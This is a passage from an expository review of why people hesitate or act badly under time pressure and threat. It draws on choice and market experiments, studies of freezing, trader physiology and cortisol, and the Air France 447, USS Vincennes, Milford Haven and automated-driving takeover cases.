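Their explanation follows from the third step that Payne and colleagues described. A person with plenty of time compares the apartments on every feature and sees that each is better in some ways, which makes it hard to commit. A hurried person uses a simpler rule, such as taking the larger one, so she doesn't face that conflict. Dhar and Nowlis also proposed that hurried people pay more attention to features that only one option has. If so, time pressure should do more to encourage a choice when those features are attractive than when they are drawbacks.

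These studies are strong evidence against the claim that time pressure alone causes paralysis. A trader who can't decide whether to sell or hold faces the kind of difficult choice in which time pressure made people less likely to put off deciding. The result also fits the disaster exercise in which agencies acted more successfully when they felt short of time.

Dhar and Nowlis's experiments don't refute Leach's theory, though, because they gave people options to choose from, and the theory concerns people without a ready plan. A simpler rule for comparing options doesn't help someone who has no options to compare. Putting off a purchase is also closer to deliberate withdrawal than to paralysis, and time pressure could reduce withdrawal without affecting paralysis.

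People are also more likely to postpone important decisions, according to a series of experiments reported in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*. Participants did this even when waiting cost them money and brought no material benefit, and whether or not the options were hard to choose between. The effect did not appear when one option was clearly better than the other. People apparently postpone important decisions because they feel such decisions should take time and effort.

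In a crash, traders have less time to decide, and the decision matters more. These experiments suggest that the shorter time should push them towards acting and the greater importance towards waiting. An experiment that varied both could show which effect is stronger. If traders hesitate mainly because the decision is important, reminding them how much money is at stake would be a poor way to get them to act. Making one option clearly better beforehand, for instance with a rule for when to sell, should help more.

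### A market with time for second thoughts

In all of these experiments, one person's choice didn't affect anyone else's options, but in a market a hasty trade changes the price that other people see. Ferri, Ploner and Rizzolli (2016), in *Trading Fast and Slow*, set up 23 small markets in which 210 students at the University of Trento traded a made-up share for ten two-minute periods. Each period, the share was equally likely to pay 0 or 10 units of play money, which the students could later exchange for euros. The share's expected value was therefore 50 units at the start and fell by 5 each period.

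In the 11 slow markets, a student who accepted a trade had ten seconds to confirm or cancel it, while the others went on trading. In the 12 fast markets, the trade was final at once, but the student then had to sit out for ten seconds. Both groups therefore waited the same time, but only the slow group could change their minds.

In the first period, the average price was 75 in the fast markets and 42 in the slow ones. The gap between the highest-priced and lowest-priced market was 320 in the fast group and 32 in the slow group. Ferri and colleagues attribute this mainly to students in the slow markets withdrawing from trades when asking prices were abnormally high. But there were only 12 fast markets, so one or two with extreme prices could account for much of the difference.

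Prices were no closer to the share's expected value when people had time to reconsider. On average they were off by 29 percent in the fast markets and 35 percent in the slow ones, where prices were consistently too low. Ferri and colleagues point out that cautious people should pay less than the expected value for a risky share. After they adjusted for this, the average error was 26 percent in both groups. But they used the same prices to estimate how cautious people were, so the adjustment was bound to make those prices look more reasonable.

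The results suggest that a short delay can stop some extreme trades without improving trading decisions in general. Students traded slightly more in the fast markets (17.6 shares per period, compared with 16.6), so there is no sign that speed led to inaction. Unlike a trading halt, the delay held up one trader at a time while the market stayed open for everyone else.

### Why a crash is different

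Most people in these experiments had little to lose. Kirchler's American participants earned $5.53 on average. Kocher's Amsterdam students could win up to €200, but took home about €17. If people are more likely to postpone important decisions, experiments with small stakes will underestimate how often traders hesitate when their job or their firm is at risk. Small stakes also produce little fear, although Kocher's hurried students, who had four seconds to make a €10 choice, said they felt more stressed than the others.

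Payne's students also knew their options. They could find every payoff and probability by opening a box, and did not have to wonder whether the figures were wrong. The staff who kept their trading programs switched off in 2010 spent their time working out whether their figures were wrong. Time pressure shortened the comparison of options in the experiments, but in a crash people spend much of their time finding out what is happening and what their options are. Simpler rules for choosing may save little of that time.

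The experimenters announced the deadlines, and people could usually see a clock. This makes adapting much easier, because a person who knows she has 15 seconds can decide at the start to look at half of the boxes. A trader in a crash has no announced deadline, so she may discover too late that she needed a simpler rule. Even with a clock in view, almost a quarter of the Munich students planned their time badly.

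Practice also matters. Payne's students lost most of their accuracy in the first 20 choices and then recovered. Traders don't face 20 similar crashes in an hour, so their performance is more likely to resemble the students' early attempts.

On the other hand, professional traders may cope with time pressure better than students do, because they have chosen a fast job and kept it. Apart from Kirchler's American sample, which came from the general population, the experiments on risk and markets used students, who hadn't been selected for working quickly. But it's hard to predict who will cope. In the Munich experiment, reasoning tests, a personality measure and students' unhurried decision times together explained at most 14 percent of the differences in how well people did under pressure. The careful students who ran out of time also chose best when they weren't rushed, so a firm that hires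 only fast decision-makers may get worse decisions on ordinary days.

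## Bodily responses to threat, in laboratories and on trading floors

Because choice experiments produce little fear, other researchers have threatened volunteers with mild electric shocks and recorded their bodily responses, or attached sensors to professional traders during the working day. Some of these responses last seconds and others last days, so they can't all explain the same kind of inaction.

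### How the body freezes

In 2007 a man attacked a police officer in an Amsterdam police office. She froze briefly before shooting him dead, and by then he had seriously wounded her. Roelofs points out that she might have escaped such bad wounds if she had fired at once, and that more people might have been injured if she had frozen slightly longer.

Freezing starts when the amygdala, a part of the brain that processes threats, sends signals to the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain. One part of this region acts as a brake by slowing the heart through the vagus nerve, holding back movement and suppressing a neighbouring part that would otherwise start fight or flight. Other signals from the amygdala keep the muscles tense. The anterior cingulate cortex, at the front of the brain, then helps to release the brake.

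The best evidence for the brake comes from rats. When researchers blocked this part of the midbrain, threatened rats still had higher blood pressure and tenser muscles, but they didn't become still and their hearts didn't slow. This suggests that frightened animals don't necessarily freeze. Stimulating the same part electrically or chemically made rats freeze. The evidence in people comes mostly from brain scans, which show activity in the same regions but are too coarse to separate neighbouring parts reliably.

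Both halves of the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heartbeat and sweating, are active during freezing. The sympathetic half speeds the heart up and the parasympathetic half slows it down, and an animal freezes only when the parasympathetic half dominates. Some common signs of fear are therefore poor evidence of freezing. Sweaty palms can accompany both freezing and fight or flight. A rapid pulse, one of the symptoms on Shiller's 1987 questionnaire, fits fight or flight better than freezing.

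### Shooting tasks and police officers

Volunteers standing on a force-sensing platform sway less when they look at angry faces, and their hearts slow. The effect is stronger in people who feel more anxious.

Looking at faces doesn't require a response, so Gladwin and colleagues, whose work Roelofs reviews, used a shooting task. Volunteers saw one of two figures on a screen and could tell from which one appeared whether they might get an electric shock. After a variable delay, the figure drew either a gun or a phone. Volunteers had to shoot as fast as possible if it was a gun and hold fire if it was a phone. In some rounds they were unarmed and could not prevent the shock.

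Volunteers froze more when they were armed, and their hearts slowed further as the moment to respond approached. A later study found that people with more activity in the periaqueductal grey while freezing then responded faster. These results suggest that freezing is partly a way of getting ready to act. If so, a trader who can still sell should freeze more than an onlooker who can't, but only until she acts. However, *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses* describes the findings on freezing and preparation in people as mixed.

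Freezing also changes what people see. Under threat of shock, volunteers got better at judging the tilt of coarse striped patterns and worse at judging fine ones. Those whose hearts slowed more also improved more on the coarse patterns. This could help someone notice an attacker, but it might be less helpful for reading small figures on a trading screen, although the experiment didn't test reading numbers.

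Real danger harms performance. *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* cites reports that police shooting accuracy drops from over 90 percent in training to 50 percent under real threat. These figures cover only officers who fired, so they don't measure how many froze. Moving targets and poor light could also explain part of the drop.

### Seconds or minutes

In the shooting task, freezing lasts through a short wait and ends with a response, which is another reason to doubt that it explains a trader's three minutes of inaction. It might still contribute in two ways. Animals freeze for longer when a threat is far away or when they have no escape route, and a slow fall in prices might resemble a distant threat. Freezing also doesn't wear off with repetition, so each new drop might cause another brief freeze. But a trader who can sell has an escape route,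 and she would have chances to use it between brief freezes. A heart monitor could help test both ideas. Her heart should slow throughout the three minutes if she is in one long freeze, and slow again after each drop if she is in a series of short ones.

### Sensors on the trading floor

Several studies have measured professional traders' bodily responses at work, including the four in the table below. The earliest is Lo and Repin's *The Psychophysiology of Real-Time Financial Risk Processing* (2001), published in a journal in 2002. Coates and Herbert measured hormones for *Endogenous steroids and financial risk taking on a London trading floor* (2008). Fenton-O'Creevy, Lins and colleagues recorded the heartbeats of market makers for *Emotion regulation and trader expertise* (2012). The largest of the four is *Real-time extended psychophysiological analysis of financial risk processing* (2022),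 by Singh, Xu and colleagues.

| | Traders | Measurements | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and Repin | 10 in Boston | Six sensors for sweating, pulse, breathing, temperature and muscle activity | 49 to 83 minutes |
| Coates and Herbert | 17 men in London | Saliva at 11 a.m. and 4 p.m. | 8 working days |
| Fenton-O’Creevy and colleagues | 25 men and 3 women in London and Copenhagen | Heart monitor | 2 to 9 days each |
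| Singh and colleagues | 55 at a global institution | Wristband for pulse, sweating, skin temperature and movement | 5 days each |

Lo and Repin matched the sensor readings to prices they recorded every second. They looked for moments when a price strayed far from its average or crossed its recent trend, and compared the ten seconds before and after with quiet periods. Brief sweating responses were the only signal that differed significantly. When volatility changed over five minutes, the strength of the trader's finger pulse differed too.

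The traders' average heart rate did not change significantly around the short price moves, so it showed no sign of the slowing that marks freezing. However, most of these moves were probably unremarkable, because Lo and Repin set the thresholds to produce roughly five to ten events of each kind per session. They also say nothing like the 1987 crash happened during their measurements.

Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues measured traders' heart rate variability during work, and they interpret high variability as a sign that a trader is regulating emotions well. A healthy heart speeds up and slows down slightly with each breath, and a larger variation indicates stronger parasympathetic control. They measured market conditions with the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to move, which ranged from about 17 to 42 on the days they studied.

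Variability was lower when the VIX was high, but the effect was small. The researchers estimated that going from the calmest day to the most volatile one would lower a trader's variability by about 0.4 standard deviations, and their model explained only about 1 percent of the day-to-day differences within a trader. The drop also suggests ordinary arousal rather than freezing, because the parasympathetic system dominates during freezing. But they averaged the readings over each day, so a two-second freeze would not have shown up.

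Singh and colleagues combined all the wristband's signals into one score for "activation", which measures how far a trader's body is from its usual state. For a single signal, the score works like this:

activation = |current value − average| / standard deviation

If a trader's heart rate averages 70 with a standard deviation of 5, both 60 and 80 give a score of 2. A freezing trader and a trader in fight or flight could therefore get the same score. The traders' periods of raised activation lasted two and a half minutes on average. But some of the signals were averages over the previous five minutes, so the method would blur a response that lasted seconds.

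Activation was highest 15 to 25 minutes after a trade, with a smaller peak five minutes before it. The traders said it usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to confirm that a trade has gone through as intended and see how it affects their profits. Of the 14 traders who discussed their results, 12 said they were typically most activated when their profits were falling or fluctuating. Some were also more activated when they had a social event to look forward to after work, so it is hard to tell from the score alone what caused the activation.

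Singh and colleagues also tested whether market movements helped predict a trader's activation over the next ten minutes. The best predictor was an index of the cost of insuring against corporate defaults, but it passed their strict test only 22 times in about 240 trader-days. They call the influence causal, but this kind of test shows only that one thing helps predict another. For example, news could move both, the market first and the trader's pulse a few minutes later.

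These studies show that trading affects traders' bodies, but none of them examined inaction. Lo and Repin put a sensor on each trader's forearm that could have shown when the hand went still, but they used it to discard readings distorted by typing or picking up the phone. Singh and colleagues had records of wrist movements, trades and prices, but they looked at what happened around trades, not at trades that someone might have been expected to make but didn't. With the same kind of data from a day of sharp falls, they could look for traders who were highly activated but stopped trading, though they would still need to find out why those traders stopped.

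### What experience changes

Three of the studies suggest that experienced traders react less. Lo and Repin compared five highly experienced traders with five less experienced ones. The less experienced group showed 11 statistically significant bodily responses to market events, compared with two in the experienced group. With only five traders in each group, one unusual person could have caused much of the difference. The experienced traders also still responded to changes in volatility.

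Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues found higher heart rate variability in more experienced traders. A difference of one standard deviation corresponded to about 15 years of experience, so if the difference comes from learning, traders learn slowly. Singh and colleagues found lower average activation in more experienced traders, and this difference also built up gradually over a career.

More experienced traders tend to be older, but age probably doesn't explain the heart results, because heart rate variability normally declines with age. Selection is harder to rule out, because traders who cope badly may leave, and those who remain after 15 years could have been calm from the start. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues think learning is more likely, because experienced traders often say they struggled with their emotions early on and learned to manage them.

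Some separate evidence suggests that bodily differences can affect who becomes an experienced trader. In *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues asked people to count their own heartbeats without taking their pulse. Traders scored 78.2 on average, compared with 66.9 for a group of students, according to Cambridge Judge Business School (2016). Traders with higher scores made more money and tended to last longer in the job.

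Traders can look calm while their bodies react strongly. Coates told the Daily Herald that the experienced traders in his study seemed quiet and in control, but underneath "their endocrine systems were on fire". This doesn't necessarily contradict the other studies, since hormones and heartbeats can behave differently.

It is also unclear how much experience helps in a crash. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues wanted to test whether experienced traders cope better when markets are volatile, but their sample of 28 traders was too small. The banks also refused to release profit figures, so the study can't show that traders with steadier hearts made better decisions.

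### A hormone that works over days

The body releases the hormone cortisol in response to stress, especially when events are unpredictable or hard to control. Coates and Herbert found that a trader's cortisol rose with market volatility and with the variance of his own results. Average daily levels rose by 68 percent over the eight-day study as volatility increased. National Geographic's *Testosterone-fuelled traders make higher profits* says that the market was nevertheless unusually stable during the study, although the researchers had hoped for turbulence.

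Their study couldn't show whether cortisol changed anyone's decisions. Coates and several colleagues therefore gave volunteers the hormone for about as long as the traders' levels had been raised (Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues, 2014, *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences*). They recruited 20 men and 16 women from the general public. For eight days, 28 of them took capsules of hydrocortisone, the medical form of cortisol. For another eight days, they took identical-looking placebos. The order varied between volunteers. The other eight took only placebos. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers testing them knew who was taking what.

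The capsules raised cortisol by 69 percent over the eight days, nearly the same increase as in the traders. On the first and last day of each treatment, volunteers chose between 45 pairs of lotteries, one of which could pay out real money.

After eight days on hydrocortisone, people preferred safer lotteries with lower average payoffs. Kandasamy and colleagues express the change as a "certainty equivalent", the sure sum that a person would accept instead of a gamble. For a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing, it dropped from £25 to £14. These sums are estimates from a model, not offers that volunteers actually accepted. The figures match a model in which the value of x pounds is x to the power r, so that

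certainty equivalent = 100 × (1/2)^(1/r)

The value of r was 0.50 with placebo, which gives £25, and 0.35 with sustained cortisol, which gives £14. A person who cared only about the average payoff would have an r of 1 and want £50.

The effect is large, but the trial was small and the change in r was only moderately significant (p = 0.022). The volunteers were not traders, and they knew the exact odds of the lotteries. Most importantly, the trial measured which option people chose, not whether they chose or how long they took, so it shows that cortisol can make people more cautious but not that it makes them freeze.

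### What happens sooner

On the first day of treatment, cortisol had no significant effect on risk-taking, although the dose more than tripled the level in volunteers' saliva. They made their choices about 90 minutes after taking the capsules, so this result doesn't cover the first few minutes of a crash either. A quicker effect is still possible. Herbert (2018), in *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking*, explains that cortisol can act on brain cells within minutes through receptors on their surface, and over hours or days by changing which genes are active.

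Any such effect may go the other way. In *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time‐dependent manner*, people gave the lowest chance of winning 20 Swiss francs that they would accept in place of a sure 10 francs. Soon after a stressful experience, they accepted worse odds than people who hadn't been stressed, but the difference later disappeared. Stress involves much more than cortisol, so this experiment doesn't isolate the hormone's effect, but it resembles a sudden price fall more closely than taking capsules for a week does.

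Drug trials have produced conflicting results. Cueva, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Kandasamy and colleagues. *Do stress hormones influence choice?*, a systematic review, lists trials in which people took more risks after a dose of hydrocortisone or a similar drug, others in which risk-taking did not change, and one in which people took fewer risks when they stood to gain.

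The conflicting results are a reason to be cautious about any simple claim that cortisol makes people avoid risk. But a dose shortly before a test is a different treatment from a week of raised cortisol, so these results aren't failed replications of the eight-day trial. A proper replication would need to raise cortisol by a similar amount for the same length of time, preferably in more people.

The trader who did nothing for three minutes was watching a price that had just started to slide, and cortisol that built up over a week can't have been a response to that. If she had already been through a week of turmoil, cortisol could have affected how she started the day, but it should have made her more willing to accept a certain loss and sell.

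### Do traders become helpless in a long crash?

Coates, a former trader, went further in University of Cambridge's *Research provides insight into irrational decision making during crashes and bubbles*, published during the 2008 financial crisis. He suggested that prolonged exposure to cortisol in a lasting crisis might leave traders in a state of "learned helplessness". They might then refuse to buy risky assets even if central banks cut interest rates.

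The term "learned helplessness" comes from experiments in the 1960s in which the psychologist Martin Seligman gave dogs electric shocks that they couldn't escape. Many of the dogs later failed to escape shocks even when they easily could have. Learned helplessness differs from defensive freezing, in which the animal is tense and ready to move. Roelofs calls the unarmed rounds of the shooting task a "learned helplessness condition", but they differ from it too. A volunteer without a gun has no way to prevent the shock, whereas a helpless animal doesn't try to escape even though it could.

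Coates's argument links several steps, and researchers have measured only some of them:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Traders' cortisol rises in volatile markets | Measured in 17 men over eight days |
| It stays high throughout a long crash | Inferred |
| High cortisol over several days makes people more cautious | Measured in one trial with 36 volunteers |
| Traders therefore buy fewer risky assets | Inferred |
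| Prices fall further because there are fewer buyers | Plausible, but nobody has shown that hormones were the cause |
| Traders become helpless | Inferred |

Coates and Herbert found that cortisol rose with the variance of a trader's results. Large gains increase variance just as large losses do, so the finding doesn't link cortisol to losses specifically. Something else about volatile days, such as longer hours or worse sleep, could also explain the rise.

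None of these studies measured traders' cortisol during a long crash. Kandasamy and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume a large, lasting rise in cortisol during the crisis of 2007 to 2009, because the volatility of American shares went from 12 percent to over 70 percent. That is a sensible guess, but cortisol doesn't necessarily increase in proportion to volatility.

The inference from cautious volunteers to traders who stop buying is weaker. Traders work within their firm's limits, often carry out customers' orders, and may have lost the money they would need to buy. Herbert notes that giving hormones to working traders would be legally, practically and ethically impossible, so researchers can't test this inference directly.

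The step from caution to helplessness is the weakest part of the argument. Kandasamy and colleagues cite evidence that prolonged high cortisol can promote learned helplessness, including a study of inescapable shocks, but their own volunteers kept making choices and preferred safer ones. Seligman's dogs could not stop the shocks, whereas traders can usually do something about their losses, even if that means selling at a bad price. The comparison fits better when a market has almost no buyers and nothing a trader tries seems to work.

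Cautious and helpless traders should also behave differently. A cautious trader who owns risky shares should want to sell them, and should buy again if the price falls low enough. A helpless trader should do neither, even when the firm has money and there are good opportunities. Traders who refuse to buy after a cut in interest rates could be in either state, or could have judged correctly that prices would keep falling.

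Trading records could help separate these explanations if researchers compared traders at the same firm who had similar limits and holdings. Traders who sold their riskiest shares and moved into government bonds would look cautious. Traders who neither bought nor sold for weeks, and ignored offers they would normally have taken, would fit Coates's description better. Cortisol samples from the same weeks would show whether the inactive traders also had the highest levels. Researchers would need to include women, since almost all the traders in the hormone and heart studies were men.

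## Pilots, plant operators and drivers taking over from automation

Flight recorders store what pilots say and how they move the controls, and driving simulators log when a driver touches the brake, whereas market data rarely show what a person saw, said or tried to do. Flight and simulator records are especially useful for studying takeovers, in which control passes from an automated system to a person during a task.

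### Air France 447

On May 31, 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris. Less than four hours later, the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The plane hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took almost two years to find the flight recorders. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, used them for its final report in 2012.

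Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the speed displays were wrong for a while. The plane crashed because it then stalled. A wing produces enough lift only if it meets the air at a fairly shallow angle. If the pilot holds the nose too high for the plane's speed, the wing stalls and the plane falls. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
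|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and one co-pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | The speed display on the left side is correct again |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns, with the plane falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
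| About 2:12 | Recovery has become almost impossible |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end |

The flight recorders show that the co-pilot at the controls was moving them almost all the time. He pulled the nose up very soon after the autopilot disconnected, and pushed the stick from side to side nearly as far as it would go. Although neither co-pilot ever mentioned the stall warning, the one flying showed neither defensive freezing nor cognitive paralysis.

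The BEA thinks his first movements were so large because of startle, emotional shock and a lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude. It found it harder to explain why he kept pulling the nose up. Before the autopilot disconnected, he had wanted to climb out of the clouds, and he may have carried on with that plan without quite realizing it. He may also have thought the plane was flying too fast. He said he had the impression they had speed, reduced the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Pulling the nose up makes sense when a plane is too fast, but it makes a stall worse. At other moments he applied full thrust, which pilots learned as part of the response to a stall at low altitude. The BEA concluded that he had combined the responses to flying too fast and to stalling, which are opposite problems.

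Several cockpit indications were misleading for the pilot. The messages on the central display mentioned a maximum speed but no minimum. A guidance bar on his main screen at times indicated that he should raise the nose. The stall warning stopped while the plane was still deep in the stall, because the measured speeds had become invalid. When he lowered the nose about half a minute later, which was the right action, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back, so lowering the nose seemed to have caused it.

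The other co-pilot was closer to overload. He had to watch the plane's path and work out what had failed, while one alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. He noticed that they were climbing and told his colleague several times to go down. But he then went back to looking for the fault, and changed a setting that kept the wrong speed on his colleague's screen for longer. After that, he concentrated on calling the captain.

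The crew was confused and overloaded, and as a result took the wrong action. Freezing might have done less harm. In the mode the flight controls had switched to, the plane would have stayed nearly level if the co-pilot had not moved the stick forward or back, although he did need to keep the wings level.

The crew had nearly two minutes between the autopilot's disconnection and the point where recovery was almost impossible. They had about 70 seconds from the long stall warning, and designers expected pilots to respond to that warning within a few seconds. The captain had only about 20 seconds after he came back, and he had not seen how the trouble began. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything, which didn't help him much.

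Other crews had misread similar events. The BEA studied earlier flights that lost their speed displays while cruising, and found that crews never seemed to carry out the emergency procedure. Nearly all of those who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. Failing to recognize the problem was therefore fairly normal, but on this flight the long climb made that failure fatal.

### The USS Vincennes

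On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter descending to attack them. They launched the missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The ship's automated tracking system correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending. The US Navy's investigation suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role.

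The emergency on Air France 447 began with faulty airspeed readings. The crew of the USS Vincennes had correct data but still mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter. Better sensors would have helped the pilots more than the sailors, who needed someone with time to check their belief against the data on the screen.

A recent attack had also shown the danger of waiting. In May 1987, missiles from an Iraqi aircraft killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the USS Stark, which did not fire back. In the drift-diffusion model, a captain who remembers the Stark lowers his threshold for firing. That helps protect him against a real attack but makes him more likely to shoot at an airliner.

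### When pilots don't know what is coming

A startle is a fast, involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Surprise occurs when events don't match what a person expected. A startle impairs thinking for up to about 30 seconds, but surprise can last as long as the situation makes no sense. The crew of Air France 447 had probably got over any startle when the long stall warning started, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but they still didn't understand what was happening.

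Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, but they usually know roughly what to expect. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions for another type of Airbus, always at low altitude and expecting the warning. They had also done an exercise on unreliable speed readings a few months before the accident. No error messages appeared in that exercise, but many did on the night of the accident.

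In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested how much this predictability matters. They gave 18 airline pilots three abnormal events from the standard training programme, both in the usual way and unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events were presented in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events were unexpected. This suggests that they had practised carrying out a response, but not recognizing when to use it. A Dutch group similarly found that surprise made airline pilots worse at following a procedure for recovering from a stall.

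The Dutch researchers then tested whether less predictable training would help. They put 20 airline pilots in a simulator of a small twin-engine propeller plane, which few of the pilots knew well. Each pilot flew 14 practice runs with a failed engine or rudder, which took about half an hour in total. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and repeated nearly identical runs. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. The researchers mixed up the order of this group's failures and varied their timing, the side they affected and the wind.

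The main test combined the practised problems in a new way. During takeoff, one engine slowly lost more than half its power. Later the rudder became much less effective. To land the plane, the pilot had to realize that slowing down with the good engine at high power would make the plane roll out of control.

| | Unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
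| Average throttle on the good engine at the critical speed | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Average time to name the rudder failure | 11 seconds | 24 seconds |

The difference in landings is very large for half an hour of practice. The first group did better mainly because they knew what to do with the throttle. Faster detection doesn't seem to explain it, because the groups took equally long to name the engine failure. The gap for the rudder failure could be due to chance, since only 12 of the 20 pilots named it correctly during the flight. Three pilots in the second group responded to losing control by adding power, which made things worse. Like the co-pilot on Air France 447, they acted on a wrong idea of how the plane was behaving.

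Such training may help somewhat less in an airline than it did in the study. The groups were small, and the pilots were tested right after practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. Three pilots in the unpredictable group had also lost control during practice and may have learned from it, although the difference between the groups remained significant without them.

Both groups also faced a problem that neither had practised, in which the displayed speed drifted slowly below the true speed after takeoff. Pilots with unpredictable practice took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The unpredictable practice had apparently taught pilots how a plane with uneven thrust behaves, but there is no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general.

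Those two minutes also show how slowly people can diagnose a fault when nothing alerts them to it. Air France 447's co-pilots noticed their speed problem within about ten seconds, because the displayed speed suddenly fell from 275 knots to 60, but they spent the rest of their time working out what it meant.

### Alarm floods

Plant operators usually face too many alarms rather than a fault with no alarm. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

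The best-known case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. Lightning disturbed the plant that morning. A valve then stayed shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up in a vessel that was still being filled. About five hours after the storm, flammable liquid escaped from a downstream pipe and exploded, injuring 26 people. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or 25 a minute.

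According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, industry guidance sets a benchmark of one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a disturbance. The operators in Milford Haven received about 25 a minute, roughly 25 times the benchmark for a disturbance. If an operator needs ten seconds to read an alarm, work out what it means and decide what to do, two operators can handle 12 a minute between them. At that rate, they would have fallen about 13 alarms further behind every minute. If one of them had only glanced at each alarm for two seconds, that would still have taken about 50 seconds of every minute.

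The flood of alarms would have overloaded anyone. It also hid the important alarms among the unimportant ones, so even an operator who worked fast could easily have spent the time on the wrong ones. But the last 11 minutes were a small part of the five hours in which someone could have noticed that liquid was going into the vessel and not coming out. The operators spent most of those five hours on the consequences of the problem instead of its cause.

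A study for HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that the problems at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery were common in industry and preventable. Human Factors 101, which cites the study, also describes an incident at an Esso plant with 12 alarms a minute. HSE recommended limiting alarms to a number an operator can monitor, and making the critical ones easy to tell apart. It also said a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm from the control system.

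Even without a flood of alarms, engineers don't assume that operators will always respond correctly. HSE's *Control systems* gives a typical failure rate of one in ten when a well-designed system needs the operator to act. It considers one in 100 the best achievable, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If a plant needs such an action once a month, these rates mean a failure roughly every ten months or every eight years. The rates are planning assumptions rather than measurements, and they don't distinguish between freezing and pressing the wrong button.

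### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured takeovers in cars far more often than in planes or plants. The largest meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a warning, or a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

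The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. This spread is between group averages, so it is a poor measure of how much individual drivers differ.

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to estimate what lengthens takeovers. Its baseline is an urgent situation in which the car has been watching the road and warns the driver with a sound. The driver is doing something visual, such as reading, without holding a device, and doesn't have to consider other traffic. The model gives these averages when one condition changes at a time:

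| Condition | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 seconds |
| Driver holds a device | 2.71 seconds |
| No warning sound | 2.66 seconds |
| Driver has to consider other traffic | 2.58 seconds |
| Low urgency | 3.43 seconds |
| Warning also vibrates | 1.80 seconds |
| No visual task | 1.95 seconds |
| Driver has to watch the road throughout | 1.62 seconds |

Urgency affects takeover time the most. Drivers take longer when they have more time, partly because they check their mirrors or adjust their position. In one experiment, drivers given a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds on average to take over. Their delay was closer to deliberate waiting than to freezing, and they could probably have been much faster in an emergency.

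Age made no clear difference to takeover time, although older people usually have slower reactions. Practice mattered more, with drivers taking over about a second faster the second time than the first. Part of that gain may come from expecting another takeover, because drivers who could anticipate a request were also about half a second faster. A driver whose car has worked perfectly for six months has no recent practice and little reason to expect a request.

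Nearly all of these studies used simulators, and only five used real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, notes that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. It also cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, in which the manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

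### Why the slowest drivers matter most

An average takeover time is a poor measure of safety, because a driver who takes over early can't make up for another who takes over too late. Suppose every driver of one car takes three seconds. With another car, 95 percent of drivers take two seconds and 5 percent take 12. The second car has the shorter average, at 2.5 seconds. But if drivers have seven seconds before a collision, nobody crashes in the first car and one in 20 crashes in the second.

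Studies can miss real differences because the dangerous cases are so rare. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a driver who is asleep and responds more slowly than 99.999 percent of others. In a million takeovers across a fleet of cars, about ten responses would be at least that slow. Many of the studies had around 20 participants, so they had almost no chance of observing such a slow response.

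Some drivers in the studies did not react at all, and researchers left them out of the average reaction time, just as the time-pressure experiments excluded people who missed the deadline. These drivers may have frozen, failed to notice the warning or trusted the car to handle the situation, but it is impossible to tell which from an average.

In the meta-analysis, conditions with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread between drivers (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever raises the average probably makes the slowest drivers slower too. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe. Earlier reviews had done roughly that. One suggested that less than seven seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver, and another that ten seconds seems adequate.

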